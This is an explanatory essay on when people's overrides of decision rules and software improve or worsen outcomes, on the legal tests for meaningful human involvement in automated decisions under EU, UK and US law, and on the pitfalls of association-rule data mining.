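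Suppose a rule with two possible answers is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its user overrides it in 80. Each override either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

| Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Cases right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 836 |
| 40 | 40 | 900 |
| 60 | 20 | 940 |
| 80 | 0 | 980 |

The first row shows the average result if she chose the 80 cases at random, since a tenth of the rule's answers are wrong. Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them correct one, so the rule must be wrong in the cases she picks at over five times its overall rate.

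The more accurate a rule is, the more selective its users must be for their overrides to improve decisions. Suppose a rule is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a user overrides 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. She corrects 90 errors but introduces 90 new ones, so accuracy stays at 90%. If the rule were right in only 70% of cases, overriding at the same rates would raise accuracy to 90%.

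The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With more than two answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. A user who corrects 30 errors, spoils 25 right answers and swaps one error for another in 25 cases makes five fewer errors than the tool, even though fewer than half of the overrides are right. The threshold also changes when one mistake is worse than the other. If leaving out stomach protection did five times as much harm as prescribing it needlessly, a doctor should add it against the tree's advice whenever the patient's chance of needing it exceeded one in six.

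### When to ignore the advice

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, add the time it takes to consider advice. Their example has a tool that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. She accepts half of the tool's answers, without being able to tell good ones from bad. When she rejects one, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, and her accuracy drops to 40%. Together they are right in:

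0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55%

She would have done better to always accept the tool's answer or never to look at it. The result is so bad because the lost time lowers her accuracy after she rejects the tool's answer. If her accuracy stayed at 60% after a rejection, she and the tool together would be right in 65% of cases, better than she is alone but still worse than the tool alone.

Suppose she can now partly tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 66% by the paper's formula. Lehner and colleagues present this as a moderate improvement, and it is better than she would do alone, but she could still get 70% by accepting everything. To beat 70% on the same assumptions, she would have to accept about 78% of the right answers and reject about 78% of the wrong ones.

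A user may do better by judging her own ability instead of the tool's. In another of their examples, she uses the tool only when she thinks she can't solve the problem unaided. If she predicts her own success correctly 70% of the time, accuracy reaches 74%, higher than she or the tool could achieve alone. This assumes that the prediction takes no time and that her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. A doctor who sees kidney patients every day and liver patients twice a year could, for example, consult the dosing tool only for the liver patients.

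The assumption that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's matters for expert flowcharts, because the people who write them often trained in the same way as their users. Suppose the user who accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones keeps her full 60% accuracy when she rejects advice. If her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, she and the tool together are right in 74% of cases. If she can solve only problems that the tool also gets right, the figure is 67%, because rejecting a wrong answer never leads her to the right one. Lehner and colleagues call the effect of such overlap small, but here it makes the pair less accurate than the tool alone instead of more accurate. They also suggest that designing tools to imitate human experts may be a mistake.

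The paper is probability theory, and its percentages are invented. It gives a standard for judging overrides but does not establish how well real people meet it.

### Recruiters who overrule a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies paid for training that often lasted weeks, but half of the workers left within 99 days. An outside firm supplied an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire anyone they preferred.

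The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could estimate its effect. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The researchers also examined 91,000 hires that 445 recruiters made from about 400,000 applicants. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired someone while an applicant with a better colour rating went unhired. On average, exceptions were 22% of the maximum possible with those applicants.

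Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) hired people whose employment was 6% shorter. The test lengthened employment by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that recruiters had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers, though they had figures on output per hour for only about a quarter of the hires. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom recruiters had passed over and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could well be due to chance. The comparison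 probably makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out passed-over applicants who were never hired.

This was not an experiment, and the data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down a job and a yellow one took it, the records would show an exception the recruiter never chose to make. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such false exceptions are less likely.

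A more important limit is that the study compares recruiters who made many exceptions with those who made fewer. It is good evidence that the frequent overriders made too many exceptions, but a recruiter's first few, made for her strongest reasons, may still have helped. The researchers mention capping the number of exceptions as an alternative to a ban.

### Planners who adjust a forecast

Results in sales forecasting are more mixed. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in which planners could change the computer's figure. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners did much better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it.

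An earlier working paper on these companies has the details. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, report the following errors, as a percentage of actual sales, for a drug company, a food company and a maker of household products:

| Adjustment | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
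| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward adjustments reduced the median but raised the mean, so a minority of them must have been badly wrong. About a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They think large adjustments do well because a planner needs courage to make one and usually has solid information. Planners seemed to make many of the small ones mainly to show that they were doing their job.

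Fildes and Goodwin put the overall improvement in the three companies at 3.6 percentage points, and say it would have been more than 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones. The table suggests that the second figure is the average for downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about 9 points. That is still well over twice the actual improvement, but the ban would also have blocked the upward adjustments that helped.

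The fourth company, a retailer, is an example of how researchers can misjudge overrides. The researchers discovered that its planners were often forecasting a figure that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out of stock, rather than the most likely sales. Measuring their upward adjustments against actual sales counted this sensible margin of safety as error, so the adjustments seemed to double the mean error, from 32% to 65%.

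People can also err by leaving a bad answer alone. In the three manufacturing companies, the forecasts that planners did not touch had a mean error of 60.5%, and repeating the previous month's sales would have cut it to 37.5%. The computer's forecasts had a lower median error than that simple method, so the software must have failed badly in a small number of cases, and planners should have stepped in there.

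### Buyers and price managers

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides of stocking software in an experiment at a car parts chain. The participants were the corporate buyers responsible for stocking, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the buyers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on products whose sales were steady or falling. Growing products have a short sales history, so the software has little data to use and a buyer's knowledge of new car models can add more.

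*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or the environment was very uncertain, but made them worse when they were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. The store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) also mistimed orders. They kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushing to place orders that it did not.

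The most informative experiments took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Software sets most of its prices, but category managers can impose a deeper discount. They follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the data. But they must choose one discount for all countries, while the software can set a different one for each. For *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these overrides at random without telling the managers. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

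Before the first experiment, the researchers used the company's forecasts to compare the profit margins expected under the manager's price and the software's. The experiment included only the half of the overrides that looked worst, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Blocking these overrides for 15 days raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because these products were earning very little, and some were losing money.

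The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides whether they looked good or bad. For the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. However, blocking the better-looking half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse-looking half seemed to increase it, but that increase could have been due to chance.

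So a retailer that banned all overrides would lose the managers' good ideas along with their bad ones. It could instead let the software screen the overrides. Lehner and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, a tool that indicates when its own advice is likely to be wrong. But two weeks is a short time in fashion, and the experiments ended too soon to observe a later effect: a shop that refuses a discount now may have to clear its unsold coats at a lower price in spring.

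How good an override looks also depends on the quality of the rule it replaces. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales staff adjust list prices locally. An analysis of past data, rather than a trial, estimated that prices optimised centrally for each market could have raised profits by up to 27% above what the company earned with local discretion. Some successful overrides may therefore only compensate for a crude rule, and improving the rule may achieve more.

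Overriding a tool therefore does not always make decisions worse. The recruiters overruled a test that had proved informative, in a job where they had little special knowledge, and the more often they did so, the worse their results were. Planners and buyers helped when they knew of something specific that the software did not account for, such as a promotion. The Allegheny call workers, who had heard the caller, also helped. Requiring a reason may help separate such cases from hunches, as it did in Goodwin's experiments. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

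### What a binding path would cost

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the rule predicts better. A decision also depends on how the patient values the possible outcomes. In the transfusion example, transfusion became the better choice when the probability of bleeding reached about 11%, but a strong objection to receiving blood raised that threshold to about 46%. If such a patient's risk is 30%, a flowchart built on the lower threshold recommends blood, but her doctor can fully accept the risk estimate and still be right to wait. A study that scored decisions by agreement with the flowchart would count this as a bad override.

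The same is true of a client who wants to keep the family home even though selling it would leave her better off. Designers should add questions about such wishes when they are common, but people's reasons are too varied for a list to cover them all, as the form with three permitted excuses for a late claim showed.

A binding rule also repeats its mistakes in every similar case. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat one patient like Mulder. If they had to follow the tree, all 1,000 patients would go without stomach protection. If the doctors were free to decide and 70% of them thought of the blood thinner, only 300 patients would go without it. The tree might still be more accurate across all patients. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) gives examples from automated pricing, in which software priced a textbook at $23 million and, in another case, thousands of products at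 £0.01. The penny prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

However, when a tool repeats an error, one correction can fix every instance, as happened with the nasal-spray rule in Shanghai. Nobody can correct the separate habits of 1,000 doctors that quickly. But somebody has to notice the tool's error first, and a person with no power to act on a doubt has less reason to look for errors.

A user who only carries out a tool's instructions also gets less of the practice she needs to recognise the rare case in which the rule fails. The Polish endoscopists' poorer results without AI may be an example of this loss of skill. Allowing users to override the tool does not solve the problem by itself, because automation bias can lead people to follow a tool they are free to ignore. The loss of skill may not matter much for a task that people will never have to do unaided.

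Rules also go out of date. Suppose a rule is right for 900 of 1,000 patients until a new treatment makes its answer wrong for a group of 100, whom any doctor can recognise. If the rule was as accurate for that group as for the others, it is now right for 810 patients. Doctors who override it for those 100 and follow it otherwise are right for 910. If the rule is binding, the figure stays at 810 until somebody rewrites it. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks had to make unforeseen changes to every rule they introduced, so most fixed paths will go out of date sooner or later.

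A hospital could make a path binding but provide a quick override for urgent cases. In Strom's trial, clinicians could lift the block, but four patients still got a necessary drug too late.

An organisation that allows no departures stops learning about the cases its rule excludes, as the bank with the 35% limit on repayments did. Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers rated red, yellow and green only because recruiters had hired some of each. But overrides are poor evidence about these cases, because people choose them for reasons that also affect the outcome. A loan officer who approves an applicant above the limit has probably picked one who seemed unusually reliable. The bank would learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants just above the limit, though some of those loans would go bad.

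## When the law counts a signature as a human decision

Some laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, or give people extra rights against them. These rules often stop applying once a person takes part, so a lender or public agency may be able to avoid them by having an employee confirm each result. The law therefore has to specify how much that employee must do. The rules would protect almost nobody if a click were enough, but the tool would save no work if she had to redo every assessment from scratch.

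### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

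In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited organisations' ability to escape the rule by adding a signature, which the word "solely" seems to allow. The case concerned credit scores and is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

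A German court asked whether SCHUFA's calculation was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA did automatically. As evidence of the effect, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The score was therefore a decision in itself, and Article 22 prohibits such a score unless an exception applies.

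The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its scores. The lender might have to explain it, but generally wouldn't have the information.

The judgment sets no percentage above which a lender counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The outcome depended on a factual finding about what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A court might well decide differently if it found that a lender approved half of its low-scoring applicants.

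### An official who signs the end point of a tree

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits agency answers 12 questions on a screen, the software displays "refuse", and she signs. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to fixed rules as well as to scores and machine learning, because a computer that applies fixed rules to a claimant's data also processes it automatically. The dispute would be about whether the refusal was based solely on that processing.

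*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection working party on what counts as human involvement in a decision. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker fails that test if she is not allowed to depart from the software's "refuse", or if she sees only the answers she typed. A caseworker who reads the file and is free to grant the claim can pass, even if she agrees with the software.

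A claimant can also use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the end point is itself the decision because officials almost always follow it. The Polish job centres, where clerks overrode fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, would be an obvious candidate for this argument. But SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas an agency that runs its own tree holds all the information a claimant might ask for. The CJEU's concern about a gap between two organisations is much weaker in that case, though its concern about circumvention still applies. How far the judgment extends to a single agency is therefore open to argument.

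The questions in the tree matter as well. A caseworker needs no judgment to answer "Is the claimant over 67?", but she does to answer "Did the claimant have a good reason for applying late?" If her view of the reason determines the result, she has arguably decided the claim herself, although she never chose the end point.

The refusal may be legal even if it counts as automated. The Dutch act that supplements the GDPR allows automated decisions that an organisation needs to fulfil a legal duty or a public task, provided they involve no profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or predict their behaviour. Many decisions under benefit and tax rules meet these conditions. An agency does not need a signature on such decisions to satisfy Article 22.

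The EU may soon change Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the European Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. In March, the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed a Council draft that seemed to leave the article's structure alone (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the next draft kept the ban and its limited exceptions.

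That draft would still loosen the contract exception by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then rely on the exception even though its staff are able to assess loans.

The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only when Parliament has its own position. The old text of Article 22 applies until the negotiations finish.

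### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and allow most automated decisions as long as there are safeguards. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

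Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, proposes a test for "meaningful" human involvement (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer must be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, have the authority to alter the decision, and review it before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because designers finish their work long before anyone decides a particular case.

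Under the draft, entering data does not count as human involvement in a decision. If a Health Advisor at NHS 111 only turns a caller's words into one of the available answers, the triage could therefore be an automated decision. A companion page, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), gives hospital software that sorts patients by urgency as an example of one. A call that a clinician takes over would be different. Classifying NHS 111 triage as automated would restrict its use, because British law allows automated decisions based on health data only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent. But this classification is an inference from a draft, and the advisor's interpretation of what the caller says may amount to more than data entry.

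Another passage in the draft could exempt some fixed paths. The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. A tree that rejects all applicants under 18 probably falls into this category. By contrast, software that judges prospective tenants by their payment behaviour and landlords' ratings does make a decision, according to the draft. A tree with 40 questions about someone's circumstances lies between these cases.

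The draft treats designers inconsistently. It treats whoever wrote a simple rule as having made the decision, so the automated-decision provisions do not apply, but it does not count writing a more complex rule as human involvement. The exemption for simple rules may make sense for payment cards, but an agency could argue that its whole benefits tree is a collection of simple rules.

The final guidance may differ. The law firm Edwin Coe expects it later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. In *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, Kennedys, another law firm, advises organisations to watch for regulations that define "meaningful". In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

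### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

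Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because a developer could warn users about the bias on every screen without reducing it. The students in Lyell's study knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong and still followed most of the wrong ones.

The high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits, their creditworthiness, their job applications, or the urgency of their emergency calls. It also includes AI in medical devices that need outside certification. A system used for one of the listed purposes is exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their tools as minor aids and to say that the person who signs makes the decision.

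These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June that postponed them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

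Many expert-written trees may never have to comply with the Act, which defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons", but includes approaches that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition (2025) count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. The Act therefore probably covers a program that combines hundreds of medical rules to reach a diagnosis, but probably not the three-question tree for stomach protection.

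A classification tree is different, because an algorithm inferred its branches from data. Suppose one hospital's committee writes a tree for emergency triage and another hospital's algorithm learns the same tree from old records. Article 14 would probably apply only in the second hospital, even though staff at both would see identical screens and the risk of automation bias would presumably be the same.

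### American rules on clinical software and insurance denials

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

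Fixed decision trees can meet this condition more easily than learned models, because their designers can show the rule, the guideline behind it and the patient's data. But they meet it only if the screen displays this information. A screen that displayed only "Start PPI!" would give the doctor no reasoning to review.

The FDA interpreted the exemption strictly in its 2022 guidance. It excluded software for time-critical decisions and software that gives one specific output instead of a list of options, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026, the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Many fixed paths give one answer per case, so this change could free a good number of them from regulation.

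The exemption depends on what a clinician can review, whether or not she does. An emergency doctor may have a complete explanation on her screen but no time to read it. Under the British draft, by contrast, someone would have to carry out the review for it to count.

American states have set rules for insurers too. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, use independent judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas has banned the use of automated systems to make these denials,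 even in part.

These laws regulate how the physician decides as well as who signs. If Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, their signatures would satisfy a rule that only required a physician to sign, but nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. Enforcement is harder when a doctor spends three minutes on a file and agrees with the software, because she may have exercised independent judgement or looked for reasons to support a refusal already on the screen.

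State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely overrides those laws for private Medicare plans, such as those in the dispute over nH Predict, and for many employers' plans. Medicare has its own rule requiring a suitably qualified professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

### Who is responsible

Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, calls the result of a token signature "quasi-automation". In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), he examines self-driving cars, police searches based on airline passenger data, and content moderation at Facebook. In each case, a person formally takes part but may have little real control. His criteria for real control closely resemble the ICO's and include enough time, suitable qualifications, access to the relevant information, and authority to change the outcome.

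The person who signs may also take the blame, a problem Wagner's title hints at. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France flight 447.

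Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows her hospital's instructions and consults an AI system, which she has reason to believe is more accurate than the average specialist. The system gives a 76% probability for one condition, and she starts the recommended treatment. The patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. Under ordinary negligence law, she may be liable if a specialist would have decided correctly. But her employer told her to trust the system and gave her little time to question it, so Holm and colleagues conclude that she was "set up" to make the mistake.

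They think that most clinicians who rely too heavily on such advice are not negligent. That seems fair to the doctor, but it could leave the patient with nobody to sue successfully. They propose no-fault compensation. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Patients there must show that the injury was not a necessary or ordinary result of treatment, but they don't have to prove that anyone was to blame. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that hospitals would take less care if nobody sued them.

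In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies still make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it. A public review would then decide whether they may proceed.

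Green's first objection fits much of the evidence from clinical experiments. But the Allegheny call workers did depart from misleading scores, and they had the time, information and training that Wagner recommends. So Green's case is strongest against rules that require a human signature without providing the conditions for a real review.

Defenders of human sign-off can reply that a named decision-maker gives a claimant somebody to question. A court can ask an official for her reasons, and an agency cannot simply blame the computer. Knowing that her name is on the decision may also make her more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a laboratory flight simulation made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Removing the official because her oversight is imperfect could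 leave claimants worse off.

This is a good argument for having an official who can explain and change the decision. It is much weaker if the official is like OQ's lender, who generally would not have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score. An appeal also doesn't require a person to have signed the original decision. An agency can let software issue the decision and guarantee that a person will reconsider it on request. But the nH Predict dispute suggests that such a right may protect few people if hardly anyone uses it.

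A signature can reduce a claimant's rights. EU and British data protection law give people the right to human intervention and the right to contest the result when a decision is automated. Those rights no longer apply once a person's involvement counts as meaningful, although the claimant may still have an ordinary appeal. If a court or regulator wrongly accepts a token signature as meaningful involvement, the claimant loses those rights even though no person really made the decision.

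### What evidence would satisfy these tests

Most of the tests concern the conditions under which someone decides. They do not require anyone to measure how far the tool predetermined the result.

| Rule | What it depends on | Evidence an organisation could provide |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the user draws on the output | Decisions with and without the output |
| ICO draft | A real review of each case by someone able to change the result | Training records, time per case, logs of opened files |
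| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand and override the system | Design documents, tests with users |
| FDA exemption | The clinician's ability to review the basis of the advice | The information on the screen |
| California's law | A qualified professional's assessment of the individual patient | The reviewer's licence, notes and time on the file |

SCHUFA comes closest to a test of influence, but it relied on a finding that the banks' decisions agreed with the scores. That agreement does not show what the banks would have decided without the scores, just as the claims reviewer's agreement with her tool in 950 of 1,000 cases does not show what she would have decided alone. The banks might have refused most low scorers anyway, for instance because those applicants had low incomes.

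The pharmacist who recalculates every dose agrees with the software 98% of the time. A court that looked only at that rate might conclude that the software makes the decisions, but under the ICO's criteria she is clearly involved in them.

But a reviewer who has little influence could also pass under the ICO's criteria. She might have the right training, spend five minutes on every file, and then persuade herself that the system's recommendation is right. Her records would look excellent. The draft requires a review to have an "actual impact on the outcome", but a log of opened files can't establish that.

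Planting wrong recommendations among her cases would provide better evidence, but none of the five rules in the table explicitly requires such a test. Green's proposal comes closer, because it would require an agency to show, before using a tool, that its staff can catch the tool's errors.

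## Data mining as an alternative, and the problem of information overload

A fixed decision tree contains only the questions its designers thought of, which is why the stomach-protection tree left out blood thinners. Data mining instead searches past records for whatever patterns they contain. A clinic that searched its own records might find that patients on blood thinners bleed more often, even if nobody on its committee had thought to ask about them.

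Data mining can itself produce a fixed decision path, such as a classification tree learned from old records. It is an alternative to a fixed path only if the decision-maker can search the data or at least see the results.

### Association rules

The classic product of data mining is the association rule, which states that records containing X also tend to contain Y. *Association Analysis*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual measures of such a rule. Support is the share of all records that contain both X and Y. Confidence is the share of records with X that also contain Y. Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all records that contain Y. A lift of 1 means that X and Y are unrelated. A higher lift means that they occur together more often than unrelated things would, and a lower lift means that they do so less often.

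The first row of this table is invented, and the other two come from the chapter. Each row describes 1,000 people.

| Rule | With X | With Y | With both | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a blood thinner → bleeds | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Drinks tea → drinks coffee | 200 | 800 | 150 | 15% | 75% | 0.94 |
| Drinks tea → uses honey | 200 | 120 | 100 | 10% | 50% | 4.2 |

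The tea and coffee rule has the highest confidence but is misleading. Of all 1,000 people, 80% drink coffee, so tea drinkers are slightly less likely to drink coffee than everyone else. The blood-thinner rule has by far the lowest confidence, even though patients on a blood thinner bleed four times as often as the average patient.

None of these measures establishes a cause. Doctors may prescribe blood thinners mostly to older and frailer patients, who would bleed more often anyway. A clinic would have to rule that out before it changed anyone's treatment.

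### Why the results multiply

Each item in a data set can stand on the left of a rule, on the right, or nowhere in it. With *d* items, that gives 3^*d* arrangements. In 2^*d* of them the left side is empty, and in 2^*d* the right side is. One arrangement, with both sides empty, belongs to both groups, so the number of possible rules is:

3^*d* − 2^(*d*+1) + 1

Six items give 602 possible rules, and 20 items give about 3.5 billion. A hospital record can contain thousands of different drugs, diagnoses and test results.

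Even a tiny data set can produce a long list of rules. *Association Analysis* gives an example with five shopping baskets and six products, which allow 602 possible rules. Requiring a support of at least 20%, which here means one basket, and a confidence of at least 50% removes more than 80% of them, but that could still leave over 100.

Many of the patterns in a long list will be due to chance. If an analyst tests 10,000 patterns with no real effect at the usual 5% level, about 500 will look significant. Suppose the data also contain 100 real patterns and the test detects 80 of them. The analyst then has about 580 significant results, about 86% of them false, and cannot tell from the list which are false.

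The tea and coffee mistake can also occur on a huge scale. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) gives an extreme example from Covtype, a public data set that researchers often use to test algorithms. When an analyst searched it for positive links using minimum support and confidence, the top 197,183,686 rules all described things that occurred together less often than chance would predict, and reading them at one per second would take more than six years.

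### What each filter discards

Nobody can use such a list without filtering it. The oldest filter is a minimum level of support and confidence. It saves reading time, and it also saves computing time because if two items rarely occur together, no larger group that includes both can be common, so the software can skip those groups.

This filter removes rare patterns, including important ones. If an analyst required a support of 10% and a confidence of 70%, only the misleading tea and coffee rule in the table would pass. The blood-thinner rule would meet neither threshold. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that infrequent patterns can be the most significant in the data, which matters in medicine, where dangerous combinations are often uncommon.

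A correction for multiple testing removes patterns that could easily be accidents. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of accepting even one false pattern below 5%, but it also rejects many real ones. In the invented clinic, chance alone would put 20 or more of the 50 bleeds among patients on blood thinners about six times in a billion. If the clinic had tested 10,000 patterns, the limit would be five in a million, and the blood-thinner pattern would pass easily. If it had tested all 3.5 billion rules that 20 items allow, the limit would be about 14 in a trillion, and the same pattern would fail because of the number of tests, even though the evidence about blood thinners had not changed.

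Analysts can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted patterns that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks patterns from least to most likely to be accidents and relaxes the limit down the ranking. With 10,000 tests, the pattern in 100th place may pass at 0.0005, a hundred times the Bonferroni limit. Hämäläinen and Webb recommend the stricter kind of control where a false discovery would be intolerable, as with a new medical treatment, and the looser kind for exploration.

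A pattern can pass any of these tests and still be useless. In one of their examples, being male, having prostate cancer and having a name that contains the letter G occur together more often than a naive calculation predicts, but only because prostate cancer occurs in men. Further tests can remove a pattern that merely adds an irrelevant item to a simpler one.

Different measures of interest rank the remaining patterns differently. *Association Analysis* ranks ten invented tables by nine such measures. In one table, X appears in 2,544 of 10,000 records and Y in only 65, but 61 of those 65 also contain X. This pattern ranks first by lift and last by correlation. The chapter concludes that no measure is best for every purpose, so an analyst who shows a manager the "top ten" patterns has already chosen a measure, perhaps without the manager knowing.

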